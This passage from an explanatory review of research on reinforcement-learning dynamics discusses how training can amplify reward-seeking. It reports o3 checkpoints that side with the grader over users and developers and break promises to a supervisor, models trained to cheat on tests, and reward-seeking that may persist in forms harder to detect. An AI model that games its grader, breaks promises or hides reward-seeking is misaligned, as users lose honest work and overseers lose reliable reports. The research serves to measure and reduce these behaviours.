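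The equation's estimate of the change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Computing $\omega$ requires the model from after each training step, so this result is less impressive than a forecast would be. In another experiment, the researchers tracked 15 features inside a larger model during training on arithmetic word problems. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active, before both levelled off.

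*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to forecasting. It uses a related equation in which the odds of a behaviour change according to how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The report fits one constant on a single training run, then uses measurements made before training to predict the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. With the same constant, the report also predicts whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. If such forecasts prove accurate elsewhere, developers could look for unwanted behaviours before a long training run amplifies them.

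### More environments with the same amount of compute

In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It presents a more general framework for such changes, called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning set-ups.

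The toy model suggests that adding environments while compute stays fixed could create one such pressure. With $N$ environments, each gets $1/N$ of the training. A habit shared by all of them still receives its full push, because every environment contributes to it. The push on each local skill shrinks to $0.24/N$, which is 0.002 with 120 environments. Local skills therefore improve more slowly, and any advantage of reward-seeking lasts longer. With unlimited training, the local skills could catch up.

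This is another possible drawback of spreading practice thinly. In Banyan and in Zhu's visual environments, researchers could see the harm in lower scores, but a model that compensates for weak local skills by reasoning about its grader might not score any lower.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave in the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, made the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

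$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the copy uses style $f$. $G_f$ means that the grader rewards $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the users (or the developers) prefer the opposite. A positive gap means that the model tends to use the style the grader rewards over the one the users (or the developers) prefer.

The documents have to describe both preferences. If they described only the grader's, a helpful model might adopt the grader's style because it inferred that users would like it too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise the statement as a test.

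They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented EU law. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, the gap between the two parties stayed flat or changed much less.

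The method also works for honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference to the grader's.

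| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 | 78 |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. The documents changed its behaviour mainly when they described a grader that rewards honesty. Its honesty therefore depended largely on what it had learned about the grader.

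These results support the idea that more reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they do not test the effect of variety, because Højmark's team compared stages of a single run rather than runs with different numbers of environments. The particular tasks may matter more than their number. For example, the average gap of gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points after researchers trained it specifically to cheat on tests, though a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed far less.

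A LessWrong commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* objected that safety training would probably strengthen a model's loyalty to its developers, and that company leadership with a strict policy on quotation marks is hard to take seriously. Only the objection about safety training applies to the honesty test.

The effect may also be specific to certain models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It differs from o3 in too many ways for this comparison to show what makes a model seek reward.

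### When variety helps the intended goal

The process that could spread reward-seeking also spreads useful skills. A model that reads its instructions carefully or writes precise search queries earns more reward in many environments, and the toy model's equations apply to these habits too. For example, Xi's model learned to search for the important details in one environment and then did the same in another.

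Good conduct may spread in the same way. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI improved models on a wide range of alignment tests by rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, using open environments and 100 training steps, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Even strong results on such tests would not show whether a model values honesty or has learned that graders reward it.

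What an agent learns also depends on how common each behaviour is when training starts. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes a rich-get-richer effect in reinforcement learning. In the example above, raising the starting chance of reward-seeking from 1% to 10% increases the push towards it about ninefold. A habit that developers want would also be reinforced more strongly if they made it common before reinforcement learning began.

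Designers can also stop a shortcut from working by varying the cue it depends on, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. The model that seemed to have come to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions might not do so if the list were sometimes missing during training. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait, which requires a reliable way to detect the trait.

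It is less clear whether variety can remove reward-seeking itself. Varying the grader should discourage habits that suit only one grader, such as writing code that passes a particular set of visible tests. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates each new grader still earns a high reward, so training would not discourage it. Moving the coin made one of two rules fail, but changing the scenarios cannot make reward-seeking fail as long as the model can tell what earns reward.

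If varied and unpredictable graders made the model guess wrong often enough to lower $r$ in the toy model to 0.35, while $l$ stayed at 0.4, the push on $p$ would become negative, at about −0.0005 per environment. These pushes would also add up across environments, so more variety would make reward-seeking disappear faster. However, Redwood Research warns that selecting against reward-seeking that developers can detect may leave behind forms that are harder to notice.
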